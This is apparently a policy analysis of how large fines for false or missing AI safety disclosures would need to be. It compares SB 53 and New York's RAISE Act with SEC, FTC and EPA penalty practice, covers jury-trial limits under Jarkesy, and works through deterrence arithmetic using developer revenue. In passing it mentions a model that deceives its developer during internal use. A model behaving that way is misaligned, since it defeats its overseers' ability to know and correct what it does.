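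The SEC can also fine individuals, with caps between a tenth and a fifth of those for companies. Under SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, only the developer can be fined for false or missing safety disclosures, so an executive who ordered a false statement would owe nothing.

#### The alternative cap based on gain

In each tier the court can go above the dollar figure, up to the violator's "gross amount of pecuniary gain" from the violation. If a company lied to investors and made $50 million as a result, the cap for that violation is $50 million even in the first tier. The statute sets no upper limit on this gain-based amount. The SEC must show that the gain came from the violation, which may be difficult when a false statement is one of many reasons customers or investors chose a company.

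Only a court can apply the gain-based cap. In cases before its own judges, the SEC must stay within dollar caps, which can be slightly lower than those in court. For one in-house provision, section 8A(g) of the Securities Act, the SEC's *Inflation Adjustments to the Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025) lists caps for companies of $108,246 for an ordinary violation and $541,227 for fraud.

A court can order disgorgement on top of the penalty. Disgorgement covers net profits, whereas the alternative cap on the penalty is based on gross gain. If the company had legitimate expenses of $35 million in earning the $50 million, it would have to disgorge $15 million, and the court could still impose a penalty of up to $50 million.

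In *Sripetch* the justices unanimously held that the SEC does not have to prove that investors lost money to obtain disgorgement. The defendant had run fraudulent schemes involving at least 20 penny-stock companies, and the SEC sought more than $4.1 million from him. The ruling suits violations that enrich the wrongdoer without causing a measurable loss, as a false safety claim might. However, *Liu v. SEC* (2020) requires the SEC to return the money to wronged investors rather than keep it for the Treasury, and the Court left open whether Congress has since relaxed that rule. If a company lied about a catastrophic risk to the general public, it is not obvious who would receive the money, so an AI statute that provides for disgorgement should specify where it goes.

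### How the SEC chooses a figure for a company

The caps leave the SEC a lot of room, and its main guidance on using it is a statement from January 2006. Fining a company for misleading its shareholders raises an awkward problem, because the same shareholders bear the cost of the fine. The statement therefore gives most weight to two questions: whether the company itself benefited from the violation, and whether a penalty would compensate injured shareholders or harm them further. It then lists seven other factors:

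- the need to deter that type of violation
- the injury to innocent parties
- how widespread complicity was within the company
- the intent of the people responsible
- how hard the violation is to detect
- whether the company took remedial steps
- how far it cooperated with the SEC

Caroline Crenshaw, then an SEC commissioner, criticised this approach in 2021, arguing that the benefit to the company is often hard to measure and that the size of a penalty should depend more on how serious the misconduct was. Her objection is even stronger for AI safety disclosures. Most of the people a catastrophe would hurt are not shareholders, so sparing shareholders is a weak reason to reduce the fine. The factor on detection, however, suits these disclosures well, since a court that weighed it would impose a larger fine for an unreported incident than for a missing transparency report, which is easier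 to detect.

The SEC's practice has changed more than its rules since 2025. Paul Atkins, who became chairman that April, was a commissioner when the agency issued the 2006 statement. *How SEC Civil Penalties Became Arbitrary* (Slovick and Lieberman, 2026) describes civil penalties as the remedy that gives the agency the widest discretion, and quotes Atkins on the "good judgement, integrity, and rectitude" that this discretion demands. The statutory caps have stayed the same, but the same conduct may lead to a smaller penalty or none under a different chairman. A drafter who wants more consistent penalties would have to put a minimum or a list of factors in the statute.

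### What companies have paid

Most of the SEC's disclosure cases end in settlements, in which the company neither admits nor denies the allegations. These cases are close to what SB 53 penalises:

| Company | Date | What the SEC alleged | Civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | July 2019 | It told investors that user data "may" be misused when it knew that misuse had already happened | $100 million |
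| Unisys | October 2024 | It described cyber risks as hypothetical after two intrusions linked to the SolarWinds hack | $4 million |
| Avaya | October 2024 | It said that an intruder had accessed a limited number of emails, and omitted at least 145 files in its cloud storage | $1 million |
| Check Point | October 2024 | It described a known intrusion only in generic terms | $995,000 |
| Mimecast | October 2024 | It played down the theft of its code and encrypted credentials | $990,000 |
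| Delphia | March 2024 | It claimed to use clients' data in AI-driven investment decisions and did not | $225,000 |
| Global Predictions | March 2024 | It falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | $175,000 |

Hackers compromised software made by SolarWinds to break into its customers' networks. The four companies that settled in October 2024 were victims of that attack, and the SEC penalised them for how they described it. Two of the five commissioners dissented, objecting that the agency was second-guessing the companies with hindsight. The SEC separately sued SolarWinds itself, but a judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025.

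The Facebook case shows how much the choice of law matters. The SEC's $100 million penalty came on the same day as the FTC's $5 billion penalty, and both concerned data that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained. The SEC's penalty was a fiftieth of the FTC's and about 0.2% of Facebook's annual revenue. It was still far above the top-tier cap for a single violation, which was then below $1 million, so it implies either more than a hundred violations or a large gain.

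Apart from the Facebook and Unisys cases, every penalty in the table is $1 million or less, so SB 53's cap is in line with what mid-sized companies have paid for misleading disclosures. Delphia and Global Predictions were small investment advisers, so their fines are weak evidence of what the SEC would seek from a frontier developer. The largest developers are similar in size to Facebook, whose penalty was a hundred times SB 53's cap.

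Penalties are lower still for missing documents. In September 2024 the SEC settled with 23 companies and individuals over late reports on share ownership and insider trades, and the companies paid between $40,000 and $750,000 each. An innocent oversight was no defence, because these filing duties do not depend on state of mind. The SEC singled out repeat late filers, who were easy to find because the filings are public and dated. A regulator could find late or missing transparency reports in the same way, but not unreported incidents.

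### Whether a federal AI office could impose fines itself

Under all the AI laws and bills that set fines for safety-disclosure violations, a court imposes the main penalty. Congress might prefer to let a specialist office impose it, since its staff would understand the technology and could act faster. The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution, which preserves the right to a jury in "suits at common law", limits this option.

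The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Jarkesy* (2024). The SEC had accused an investment adviser, George Jarkesy, of fraud and fined him and his firm $300,000 in its own tribunal. There was no jury in that forum, the judge worked for the agency, and an appeals court had to accept the agency's factual findings if the record supported them. The Supreme Court held that Jarkesy had a right to a jury. Its reasoning had two steps:

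1. It asked whether the case was the kind that courts of law traditionally heard. The remedy was "all but dispositive", because a fine meant to punish or deter is a legal remedy. The close resemblance between securities fraud and ordinary fraud confirmed the answer.
2. It asked whether the case fell within an exception for "public rights", such as tax collection and immigration, which Congress may assign to an agency. It did not, because the claim was in the nature of a common-law suit.

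A fine for a false statement about catastrophic risk looks much like the fine in *Jarkesy*, because both are meant to punish and deter misrepresentation of material facts. A federal AI office that imposed such a fine and made it binding would very probably lose in court.

It is less clear whether a jury is required when a document is missing. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), the Court let an agency fine employers for unsafe workplaces without a jury because Congress had created a claim unknown to the common law. *Jarkesy* distinguished that decision without overruling it. The duty to publish a frontier AI framework also has no obvious common-law counterpart, so the government could rely on *Atlas Roofing*. The company would answer that the remedy matters most and that *Jarkesy* gives courts reason to read the older case narrowly. Departures from a framework fall between false statements and missing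 documents, since a company could compare the charge to breach of a promise.

#### The route that the Court approved in 2026

In *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026), the Supreme Court showed how an agency can still take part in penalising companies. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had assessed penalties of about $57 million against AT&T and $47 million against Verizon for failing to protect customers' location data. The justices upheld the procedure by eight votes to one, because the FCC's orders did not oblige anyone to pay. If a company refuses, the Justice Department has to sue within five years and prove the whole case afresh to a jury. The dissenter, Justice Clarence Thomas, agreed on the jury question but would have given the carriers their money back.

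The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) draws out what Congress could copy. For an AI office, a clause on this model would need these features:

- The office can investigate, make findings and propose a sum, but cannot seize assets or otherwise collect the money.
- An unpaid order carries no interest and no extra penalty.
- The office cannot hold the unpaid order against the company in other decisions, for example by refusing to renew its registration. It can consider the underlying facts again if the company has a chance to contest them.
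- Before the company has to pay, a court hears the facts and the law from the beginning, with a jury if the company wants one.

The FCC's statute provides for a "trial de novo". The Yale Journal on Regulation's *Finding Jarkesy’s Limit* (2026) stresses the right to a jury before any penalty becomes enforceable, so a new statute would be better if it mentioned the jury expressly.

These conditions also restrict daily fines. An AI office could not charge a company another $1 million for each day it left the office's own penalty order unpaid. Congress could still let the fine grow for each day the safety report was missing, because the government would have to prove those days to the jury.

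A non-binding order may still be useful in a disclosure regime. It puts an official finding on the record, and the Court held that damage to a company's reputation does not by itself trigger the right to a jury. But a well-funded developer can decline to pay and wait, and the Justice Department may never sue, either because it has other priorities or because it finds the evidence weak.

Congress could reduce that dependence by letting the office bring its own lawsuits, which the Congressional Research Service also lists as an option. The FTC, for example, must first offer a civil penalty case to the Justice Department, but it can sue in its own name if the department does not act within 45 days. Congress could also let the company choose between the agency's tribunal and a court, on the theory that a company that picks the tribunal waives its right to a jury. *AT&T* appears to support this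 option, but the Court did not rule on it. Settlements do not raise the jury issue. The SEC concluded its October 2024 cyber cases in-house, four months after *Jarkesy*, because the companies consented.

A jury would decide whether the developer broke the law, but under *Tull v. United States* (1987), Congress can let the judge set the penalty amount. It is less clear whether disgorgement requires a jury. Justice Thomas raised the question in *Sripetch*, and the American Bar Association's *The SEC's Disgorgement Power Stays Broad (for Now)* (2026) predicts further litigation over it.

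None of this prevents the state fines, because the Seventh Amendment binds only the federal government. The validity of the $1,000 daily charge that a New York agency can impose depends on New York's own constitution. The FRONTIER Act also avoids the problem, because it relies on lawsuits.

### Both regimes beside a $1 million cap

The table applies the 2026 amounts to a large frontier developer with no earlier orders or violations. Each case assumes that the court finds one violation and that the conduct falls within the agency's authority.

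| Case | SB 53 | FTC | SEC, in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| A required report is three weeks late through carelessness | Up to $1 million | No civil penalty | Up to $118,225, if it was a securities filing |
| A reckless false safety claim, with no proven gain or risk of loss | Up to $1 million | No civil penalty | Up to $591,127 |
| The same claim, with a significant risk of substantial investor losses | Up to $1 million | No civil penalty | Up to $1,182,251 |
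| The same claim, which brought the company $200 million | Up to $1 million | No civil penalty, though refunds are possible | Up to $200 million |

California's cap for a late document is more than eight times the SEC's. The gap is smaller for a reckless lie, and the SEC's cap is the higher one once investors stand to lose substantial sums. The difference is largest when a company profits from the lie, because SB 53's cap stays at $1 million however much the company made.

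The FTC column changes if the developer is already under an order that covers its safety claims. Each violation would cost up to $53,088, so the maximum total would pass $1 million at the nineteenth. If the order required the late report and the court counted each day as a separate violation, a three-week delay would cost up to about $1.1 million, slightly more than SB 53 allows for a single violation.

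## How the EPA calculates a penalty for missing or false reports

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) penalises companies that fail to report physical dangers, so its practice resembles the AI laws more closely than the FTC's or the SEC's does. The missing information would mostly have protected workers and neighbours, not customers or shareholders.

Two reporting duties that the EPA enforces resemble those of a frontier developer. Section 313 of the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA) requires facilities that make or use certain toxic chemicals to report every July how much they released into the air, water and land. Like transparency reports, these reports are public and due on a schedule. Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) requires a company to tell the EPA when it learns that a chemical it makes, processes or distributes may pose a substantial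 risk. As with critical safety incidents, the company has to judge for itself whether what it has found is serious enough to report.

The cap is $71,545 for a section 313 violation and $49,772 for a section 8(e) violation, according to eCFR's *Statutory civil monetary penalties, as adjusted for inflation, and tables*, current to July 16, 2026. Both caps apply separately to each day a violation continues. Like the FTC's and the SEC's caps, they have not changed since January 2025.

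The maximum penalty for a missing toxic release report would pass SB 53's $1 million cap on the 14th day, and the maximum for a withheld risk notice would pass it on the 21st. After a year, the maximums would be about $26.1 million and $18.2 million. The EPA's penalty policies usually produce far lower amounts.

### Benefit plus gravity

The general method comes from two policies that the EPA issued on February 16, 1984, and that still appear in EPA's *Enforcement Policy, Guidance & Publications*. It has four steps:

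1. Estimate the economic benefit, meaning what the company gained or saved by breaking the rule. If a plant never carries out a $100,000 emissions survey, it saves the whole $100,000. If it carries out the survey a year late and could earn 8% on the money in the meantime, it gains $8,000.
2. Add a gravity component for the seriousness of the violation.
3. Adjust the result for the company's history, its cooperation and whether it broke the rule on purpose.
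4. Reduce the penalty if the company can show that it is unable to pay.

The EPA (2025) listed much the same factors when it last raised the penalty caps: the seriousness of the violation, good-faith efforts to comply, economic benefit and ability to pay.

The penalty must at least remove the benefit, because a company that saves $100,000 and pays $60,000 still gains $40,000 from the violation and ends up better off than competitors who paid for the survey. Taking back exactly $100,000 would only return the company to where it started. A company that might escape detection would still have a reason to take the chance, so the gravity component has to supply the deterrent.

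For toxic release reports, the EPA uses the same elements differently. Under its *Enforcement Response Policy for Section 313* (1992), staff start with a table of gravity amounts, and no settlement can be lower than the economic benefit the company gained. This is presumably because a single report costs little to prepare, and estimating the savings from each one separately would take more effort than it is worth.

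The section 313 policy also leaves out part of the third step. The EPA applies strict liability and does not reduce the penalty for a company that didn't know about the rule, because it does not want to encourage ignorance and the law requires only readily available information. If the violation was knowing or wilful, however, the EPA may seek per-day penalties or refer the case for criminal prosecution.

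### A late report, worked through

One axis of the gravity table is the circumstance level, which reflects how much the violation deprived the public and the government of accurate, timely information. The other is the extent level, which reflects the quantity of the chemical and the size of the company. Extent A covers facilities that have at least 50 employees, handled at least ten times the reporting threshold, and belong to a corporate group with at least $10 million in sales. Extent C covers smaller companies that handled less than ten times the threshold.

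These are the amounts in the February 2017 version of the policy:

| Level | Typical violation | Extent A | Extent B | Extent C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Report a year or more late | $40,779 | $27,730 | $8,156 |
| 2 | Failure to keep records | $32,623 | $21,205 | $4,893 |
| 3 | Inaccurate data | $24,467 | $16,312 | $2,447 |
| 4 | Report less than a year late (starting amount) | $16,312 | $9,787 | $1,631 |
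| 5 | Inaccurate data that the company discloses after November 30 | $8,156 | $4,893 | $816 |
| 6 | Inaccurate data that the company discloses by November 30 | $3,262 | $2,121 | $326 |

The EPA adjusted its penalty policies for inflation again in 2024, so the amounts are now somewhat higher. For minor errors, such as a missing page, the EPA usually only sends a notice at first and gives the company 30 days to correct the form.

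Suppose that a large manufacturer files on October 11 a report that was due on July 1. The EPA uses these dates in its own example and counts the report as 102 days late. The penalty starts at the level 4 amount and rises towards level 1 over the year:

$16,312 + (102 − 1) × ($40,779 − $16,312) ÷ 365 = $23,082

Each extra day of delay adds about $67 to the penalty. The statute would allow up to $71,545 a day, or about $7.3 million for the whole delay, so the calculated penalty is roughly 0.3% of the maximum.

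The EPA then adjusts the $23,082 for the company's conduct:

| Company's conduct | Adjustment | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One earlier violation within five years | +25% | $28,853 |
| No earlier violation, no special credit | None | $23,082 |
| Basic self-disclosure | −25% | $17,312 |
| Full credit for cooperation and for good-faith compliance | −30% | $16,157 |
| Self-disclosure that meets every condition | −50% | $11,541 |

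Two earlier violations add 50%, and three or more add 100%. A company cannot combine the credit for cooperation with the discount for self-disclosure. If it saved $20,000 by putting off the work behind the report, a settlement must be at least $20,000, whatever discounts it earned.

The EPA calculates a separate penalty for each chemical at each facility in each year, so the total grows with the number of reports. If the manufacturer had been equally late for two chemicals at each of three plants, the penalty before adjustments would be about $138,500. In a real case, *In re Steeltech, Limited* (Environmental Appeals Board, 1999), an EPA judge used the policy to assess $61,736 for nine reporting violations, or about $6,860 each.

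The EPA reserves the full daily cap for a company that has already resolved complaints over two earlier reporting periods, or one that still refuses to file 30 days after the EPA has resolved a complaint against it.

### The DuPont PFOA settlement

The closest federal precedent for an AI developer that withholds its own risk data is the Section 8(e) case against the chemical company DuPont. DuPont used perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA) at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia to make materials including some Teflon products. PFOA persists in the environment indefinitely, and tests had found it in the blood of 95% of Americans sampled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*.

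The EPA filed complaints in July and December 2004 alleging four violations and later added four more based on information it obtained after the case began. Seven of the eight concerned section 8(e). The EPA (2005) divided the withheld information into three kinds: human health information, environmental contamination and animal toxicity studies. DuPont had obtained some of it as early as 1981 and some as recently as 2004.

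The 1981 information came from blood samples taken from pregnant workers. The EPA alleged that PFOA had passed from at least one of them to her fetus, and that DuPont had found the chemical in public drinking water near the plant in the 1980s. Inside Justice's *Record EPA Penalty Calls for Action, Not Celebration* noted that the undisclosed results included studies of potential birth defects. The EPA received much of this information only because Robert Bilott, a lawyer for people living near the plant, obtained DuPont's internal documents in a lawsuit and gave them to the agency.

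In December 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million, then the largest administrative penalty in the EPA's history, and to spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects. It admitted no liability. According to *DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades*, a spokesperson said the company had interpreted the reporting requirements differently from the EPA. An AI developer could make the same defence, because it has to judge whether a model's deception "materially" increased catastrophic risk to know whether it must report the incident.

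DuPont's sales were then about $27 billion a year. The Los Angeles Times put the theoretical maximum penalty at about $300 million.

| Measure | Amount | Share of a year's sales |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical maximum | About $300 million | About 1.1% |
| Penalty and projects together | $16.5 million | About 0.06% |
| Penalty alone | $10.25 million | About 0.04% |

DuPont's penalty equaled less than four hours of its revenue and about 3% of the theoretical maximum the EPA could have collected. That maximum was large mainly because the delay was so long. At the original TSCA cap of $25,000 a day, the maximum penalty for withholding a single notice for 20 years would be $182.5 million.

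The case also shows a weakness in how regulators usually estimate economic benefit. By not sending a risk notice, a company saves only the cost of writing a letter. Its main gain is the time before regulators, customers and neighbours react, which is much harder to value. If the EPA had counted even a small part of DuPont's profits from PFOA products since 1981, the benefit alone could have exceeded the penalty.

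Later events suggest how useful such information is to a regulator. Under a 2002 order, DuPont had to provide alternative drinking water or treatment only where PFOA exceeded 150 parts per billion. The EPA lowered that level to 0.50 in 2006, a 300-fold reduction, and to 0.07 in 2017. EPA's *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company and The Chemours Company PFOA Settlements* attributes the 2006 change to advances in the science of PFOA's health effects. The agency also used site information, some of it gathered through the settlement, so the withheld data was only part of the reason.

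Most of the project money was for producing more safety information. DuPont set aside $5 million to test whether nine of its products could break down into PFOA, and $1.25 million for safer chemistry teaching in local schools. The testing proved harder than expected, and in 2013 a consent order redirected the remaining $1.5 million to laboratory instruments for two universities. An AI settlement could pay for independent testing of a model, but it should specify where the money goes if the testing can't be completed.

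In December 2010, the Environmental Appeals Board's *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company* (2010) closed another TSCA penalty case against DuPont. The consent agreement listed studies that DuPont itself had designated as section 8(e) material. The second case is only weak evidence that the first penalty failed to deter DuPont, because the company may have completed many of those studies before 2005.

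### The discount for self-disclosure

The EPA offers a lower penalty to companies that report their own violations, because regulators cannot rely on private lawsuits to uncover every hidden study. To qualify under the section 313 policy, a facility must disclose the violation in writing before the EPA notifies it of an inspection or contacts it about compliance. If a report is missing, the facility must also file it promptly.

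A facility that voluntarily discloses a violation gets a fixed 25% reduction in its penalty. It can get up to another 25% if it disclosed the violation within 30 days of discovering it, took concrete steps to prevent another (such as hiring someone to manage compliance) and had no violations in the previous two reporting years. Under its general Audit Policy, the EPA can also remove the entire gravity component for companies that find, disclose and correct violations quickly, although it may still recover the economic benefit of the violation.

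The discount weakens deterrence because it makes breaking the rule cheaper. A company can skip a report, watch for signs of an inspection and still pay less if it confesses in time. The 30-day limit makes this harder, but the period starts when the company discovers the violation, and often only the company knows when that was. The discount also goes to companies that would have confessed without it.

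A 50% discount may also be too small to persuade companies to confess their best-hidden violations. In the worked example, a company pays $11,541 if it confesses and $23,082 if it is caught. A company that cares only about money would confess only if it thought the chance of detection was above one half, or above three quarters with the basic 25% discount. DuPont kept some of its data from the EPA for more than 20 years, so it might reasonably have put the chance much lower.

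The EPA limits the discount in two ways. A settlement must still recover the full economic benefit the company gained from the violation, and the policy normally gives no discount for violations that inspectors would almost always find themselves, such as missing records. For inaccurate data, the discount depends on when the company makes the correction. A large company pays $3,262 instead of $24,467 if it corrects its data by November 30, and $8,156 if it corrects the data later. The EPA chose November 30 because later corrections miss the first public release of that year's toxic release database.

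An AI penalty policy could use the same logic. A developer should get no discount for admitting that a transparency report is missing, but a large one for revealing an unreported incident. A developer that corrects a false safety claim before releasing the model should pay much less than one that waits until people are using it. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act mentions such discounts, although a court might consider a violation less severe if the developer confessed early.

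### Applying the method to AI

The EPA's basic formula also works well for AI disclosures. Suppose a developer's framework promises a $3 million outside evaluation before each release, and the developer skips it. Its economic benefit is the $3 million it saved plus whatever it earned by releasing the model sooner. SB 53 caps the penalty for one violation at $1 million, so the developer would still be at least $2 million ahead. A drafter who wants to remove the benefit, as the EPA does, needs a cap that can rise above it.

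When a developer merely fails to publish a document it has already written, it saves almost nothing, and nearly all of the penalty has to come from the gravity component. The EPA's tables are much less helpful here. They measure extent by the quantity of a chemical, and toxicity enters through the government's decision to put the chemical on the reporting list. Regulators have no agreed equivalent for AI:

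- Training compute is measurable, but it indicates the size of a model better than its danger.
- The number of users measures exposure, but a model that deceived its developer during internal use may have had no outside users at all.
- The danger thresholds in a company's own framework come closest to a toxicity rating. However, the company sets them, so tying fines to them would reward developers for setting them high.

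Company size would not distinguish between large frontier developers either, because the EPA's upper bracket starts at $10 million in sales and they all have more than $500 million in revenue.

The circumstance levels are easier to adapt because they depend on what information was lost and for how long, which a court can establish without measuring how dangerous a model is. The EPA charges a large company less for inaccurate data ($24,467) than for a report that is a year late ($40,779). That ranking makes sense for emissions estimates, where honest errors are common and prosecutors can bring criminal charges for deliberate falsehoods, but it should probably change for AI disclosures. A false claim that a model passed a safety test can do more harm than a missing report, because people may rely on it.

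A state could set these levels in guidance instead of a statute, as the EPA does in its penalty policies. The EPA's administrative judges generally follow the policies even though they are not binding. California's attorney general could publish a similar policy for SB 53 within the existing $1 million cap, though a court would still decide each penalty. The first version could have a few broad levels of seriousness, which the office could refine as developers report incidents.

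## How large a fine must be to deter a frontier developer

The EPA relies on the gravity component to deter companies that might escape detection, but it doesn't calculate that component from the chance of detection. Economists have a rule for doing so, which goes back to Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Becker treated breaking the law as a choice people make by comparing what they expect to gain with what they expect to lose.

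Let G be the company's gain from the breach, F the fine, and p the chance that the government catches the company and makes it pay. A company that breaks the law keeps G and pays p × F on average. The fine therefore deters when

p × F > G, or equivalently F > G ÷ p

If a breach is worth $1 million and one violator in four pays a fine, the fine has to exceed $4 million.

Here, p is the chance that the attorney general learns of a breach, sues, and wins. If the office has a 50% chance of learning of the breach, a 60% chance of then suing, and an 85% chance of then winning, p is about 25%. F is the fine a court would actually impose, which may be far below the cap. DuPont, for example, paid about 3% of the theoretical maximum for withholding its data on PFOA.

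The fine can be smaller if the court also makes the violator give up its gain. It then only has to exceed G × (1 − p) ÷ p, which is three times the gain at p = 25% instead of four. The fine must be larger if the company pays years after the breach, because it can invest the money in the meantime. At a return of 8% a year, a fine paid four years after the breach must be about 36% higher to deter equally well.

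A legislature can save money by hiring fewer investigators and setting larger fines, but only up to a point. Raising p in the formula takes investigators and lawyers, whereas raising F takes only an amendment. However, a company can't pay more than it has, and a larger fine does more harm when a court punishes an innocent company. Very large fines for small breaches also weaken the incentive to avoid worse ones. If the fine for a late report is as large as the fine for a false one, a developer that is already late has less to lose by lying about why.

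### When to use the harm instead of the gain

*The Economic Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2000) surveys the usual economic approach, in which the best fine in the simplest case is the harm divided by p, the probability that the state catches the violator. If a breach does $1,000 of harm and the state catches a quarter of violators, the fine is $4,000. The violator then expects to pay $1,000, the same as the harm, and breaks the rule only when it gains more than that.

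This approach allows some breaches by design. Suppose that a developer has an urgent security update ready, but its transparency report will take another week. Waiting would cost $5 million, and the missing report would do $200,000 of harm. If p is 50%, a harm-based fine is $400,000, so the developer releases the update and risks the fine. A gain-based fine would be over $10 million, so the developer would hold the update back, and the net loss to everyone would be $4.8 million.

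Harm is therefore the better basis for a fine when a breach is sometimes justified and the damage can be estimated. A late document fits that description fairly well, but a lie about a safety test does not, because a developer never needs to lie to release an urgent update. The fine for a lie should exceed any gain the company is likely to make from it.

The harm from catastrophic risk is very hard to estimate. Suppose concealing an incident raises the chance of a $1 billion disaster by one percentage point. The expected harm is $10 million, so if the chance of detection is 10%, the fine should be $100 million. If the true increase is a tenth of a point, the fine should be $10 million, and nobody can currently tell which estimate is right. The company's gain is easier to estimate because it usually appears in its accounts or plans, so it is a better basis for the minimum fine.

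*Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1992) shows that the best fine rises with enforcement costs that depend on the number of violations, while fixed costs, such as rent on the attorney general's offices, do not directly affect it. If each successful lawsuit costs the state $3 million, that alone justifies adding $3 million to a harm-based fine, which is three times SB 53's cap.

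### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn and spend

Anthropic's figures are more reliable than OpenAI's because Anthropic had to file accounts with the SEC before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. OpenAI is still private, and its recent figures come from leaks.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $10 billion (unnamed source) | $16.96 billion (SEC filing, unaudited) |
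| Annualised revenue, end of September | Close to $50 billion (leaked investor documents) | About $71 billion (SEC filing) |
| Annualised revenue, end of October | No figure | $81 billion (SEC filing) |
| Operating expenses, July to September | No figure | $17.5 billion (SEC filing) |
| Operating result, July to September | No figure | Loss of $567 million (SEC filing) |

The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports OpenAI's quarterly revenue and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have historically calculated revenue differently. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) gives Anthropic's quarterly revenue, and Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) gives its expenses. Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* gives Anthropic's annualised figures.

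Several outlets put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $70 billion in September. The Financial Times later corrected this to about $50 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026). Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) traced the mistake to investors who applied a 70% growth rate to an August figure of $40 billion. But a person familiar with the matter told CNBC that the higher figure included gross revenue from OpenAI's partnerships.

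The examples below assume revenue of $70 billion a year, close to Anthropic's rate at the end of September. At that rate, a company takes in $1 million about every 7.5 minutes. The interval is about 10.5 minutes at OpenAI's $50 billion a year and 6.5 minutes at Anthropic's October rate.

CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, more than half of its operating expenses. Anthropic had also committed to pay $69.8 billion under purchase contracts and leases in the twelve months after September, or about $1 million every 7.5 minutes. Nolan put the company's cash, short-term investments and available credit at $146.6 billion, so ability to pay does not constrain the size of a fine.

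### A skipped document and a false statement

Whether a fine deters a company depends on how much the company would gain from the particular breach, not just on its revenue. Even a company with $70 billion in revenue has no reason to risk a $1 million fine to save $1,000. These gains vary enormously from one breach to another.

Suppose a developer saves $100,000 in staff time by not writing a required document. If the fine is $1 million, compliance is cheaper once the probability of being fined exceeds 10%. Anyone can see that a transparency report is missing, so the probability is likely higher than that as long as the attorney general is willing to sue. The saving may also be smaller than $100,000. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the requirements would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed.

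SB 53's cap is therefore high enough to deter developers from skipping ordinary paperwork, provided that courts are willing to impose fines that large. If a judge would impose only $50,000 for the missing document, the developer would save money by not filing it, even if the state caught every violation.

Now suppose that a developer falsely states that it has finished a safety evaluation, and so avoids delaying a model by two weeks. Assume that the delay would have affected 5% of its revenue:

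G = $70 billion × 5% × 14 ÷ 365 = about $134 million

At p = 25%, the fine must exceed about $537 million, which is more than 500 times SB 53's cap and about 0.8% of the company's annual revenue. With a $1 million fine, lying is profitable if it avoids as little as 40 minutes of delay.

All of these inputs are assumptions, and the table shows how much the required fine changes when they change. Each later row differs from the first only as described.

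| Assumption | Gain | Fine needed at p = 10% | At p = 25% | At p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $70 billion revenue, 5% affected, 14 days | $134 million | $1.34 billion | $537 million | $268 million |
| $50 billion revenue | $96 million | $959 million | $384 million | $192 million |
| 1% of revenue affected | $27 million | $268 million | $107 million | $54 million |
| 20% of revenue affected, 30 days | $1.15 billion | $11.5 billion | $4.6 billion | $2.3 billion |
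| Gain is 15% of the affected revenue | $20 million | $201 million | $81 million | $40 million |
| $500 million revenue | $0.96 million | $9.6 million | $3.8 million | $1.9 million |

The weakest assumption is that the developer would lose all the affected revenue. A company that releases a model later avoids some costs, and some customers would buy two weeks later. The 15% row allows for this by using Anthropic's adjusted operating margin for the third quarter, which excludes stock-based pay and charitable charges. But 15% is probably too low, because most of a developer's computing contracts cost the same whether or not a model is on sale, so a delay reduces revenue more than it reduces costs.

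Other factors raise the gain. A customer who moves to a rival during the delay may not return, and both companies are cutting prices to win customers. A failed safety test might also force a developer to retrain the model. Anthropic told investors that a training run may last weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*, 2026).

A $1 million fine doesn't deter this lie in any cell of the table. In the last row, which describes a company right at the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer, the fine would deter the lie only if p were above 96%. At p = 25%, New York's $3 million cap for later violations deters those that would gain the company up to $750,000. Under the FRONTIER Act's cap of $1 million a day, the maximum fine would exceed $537 million only if the violation continued for about a year and a half.

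### Evidence on fines that worked and fines that did not

The formula assumes that companies estimate p and respond to it. Shimshack and Ward tested this in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), using American pulp and paper mills, which must report their water pollution every month. They compared each mill's violations with recent fines against that mill and against other mills in the same state. One additional fine cut the violation rate across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. The effect was almost as strong on the other mills as on the fined mill. Sanctions without a fine, such as warning letters, had no detectable effect.

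After one mill was fined, the others seem to have concluded that the regulator was more willing to act than they had thought. That raises p in the formula but doesn't change the amount they would owe. If frontier developers reason the same way, even a small first penalty under SB 53 could affect all of them.

Fines may have a weaker effect on AI developers. A mill can often avoid a violation by operating more carefully, which probably costs far less than delaying a major model. Mills also reported their own pollution figures, so some of the improvement could reflect changes in reporting rather than cleaner water, although mills risked criminal prosecution for false reports.

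New York City's law on hiring algorithms, under which both p and F are low, appears to have produced few disclosures. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an annual bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

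Nobody knows how many of the employers that posted no bias audit broke New York City's Local Law 144. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and an employer that decides its tool falls outside the definition doesn't have to tell anyone, so the researchers called the result "null compliance" instead of non-compliance.
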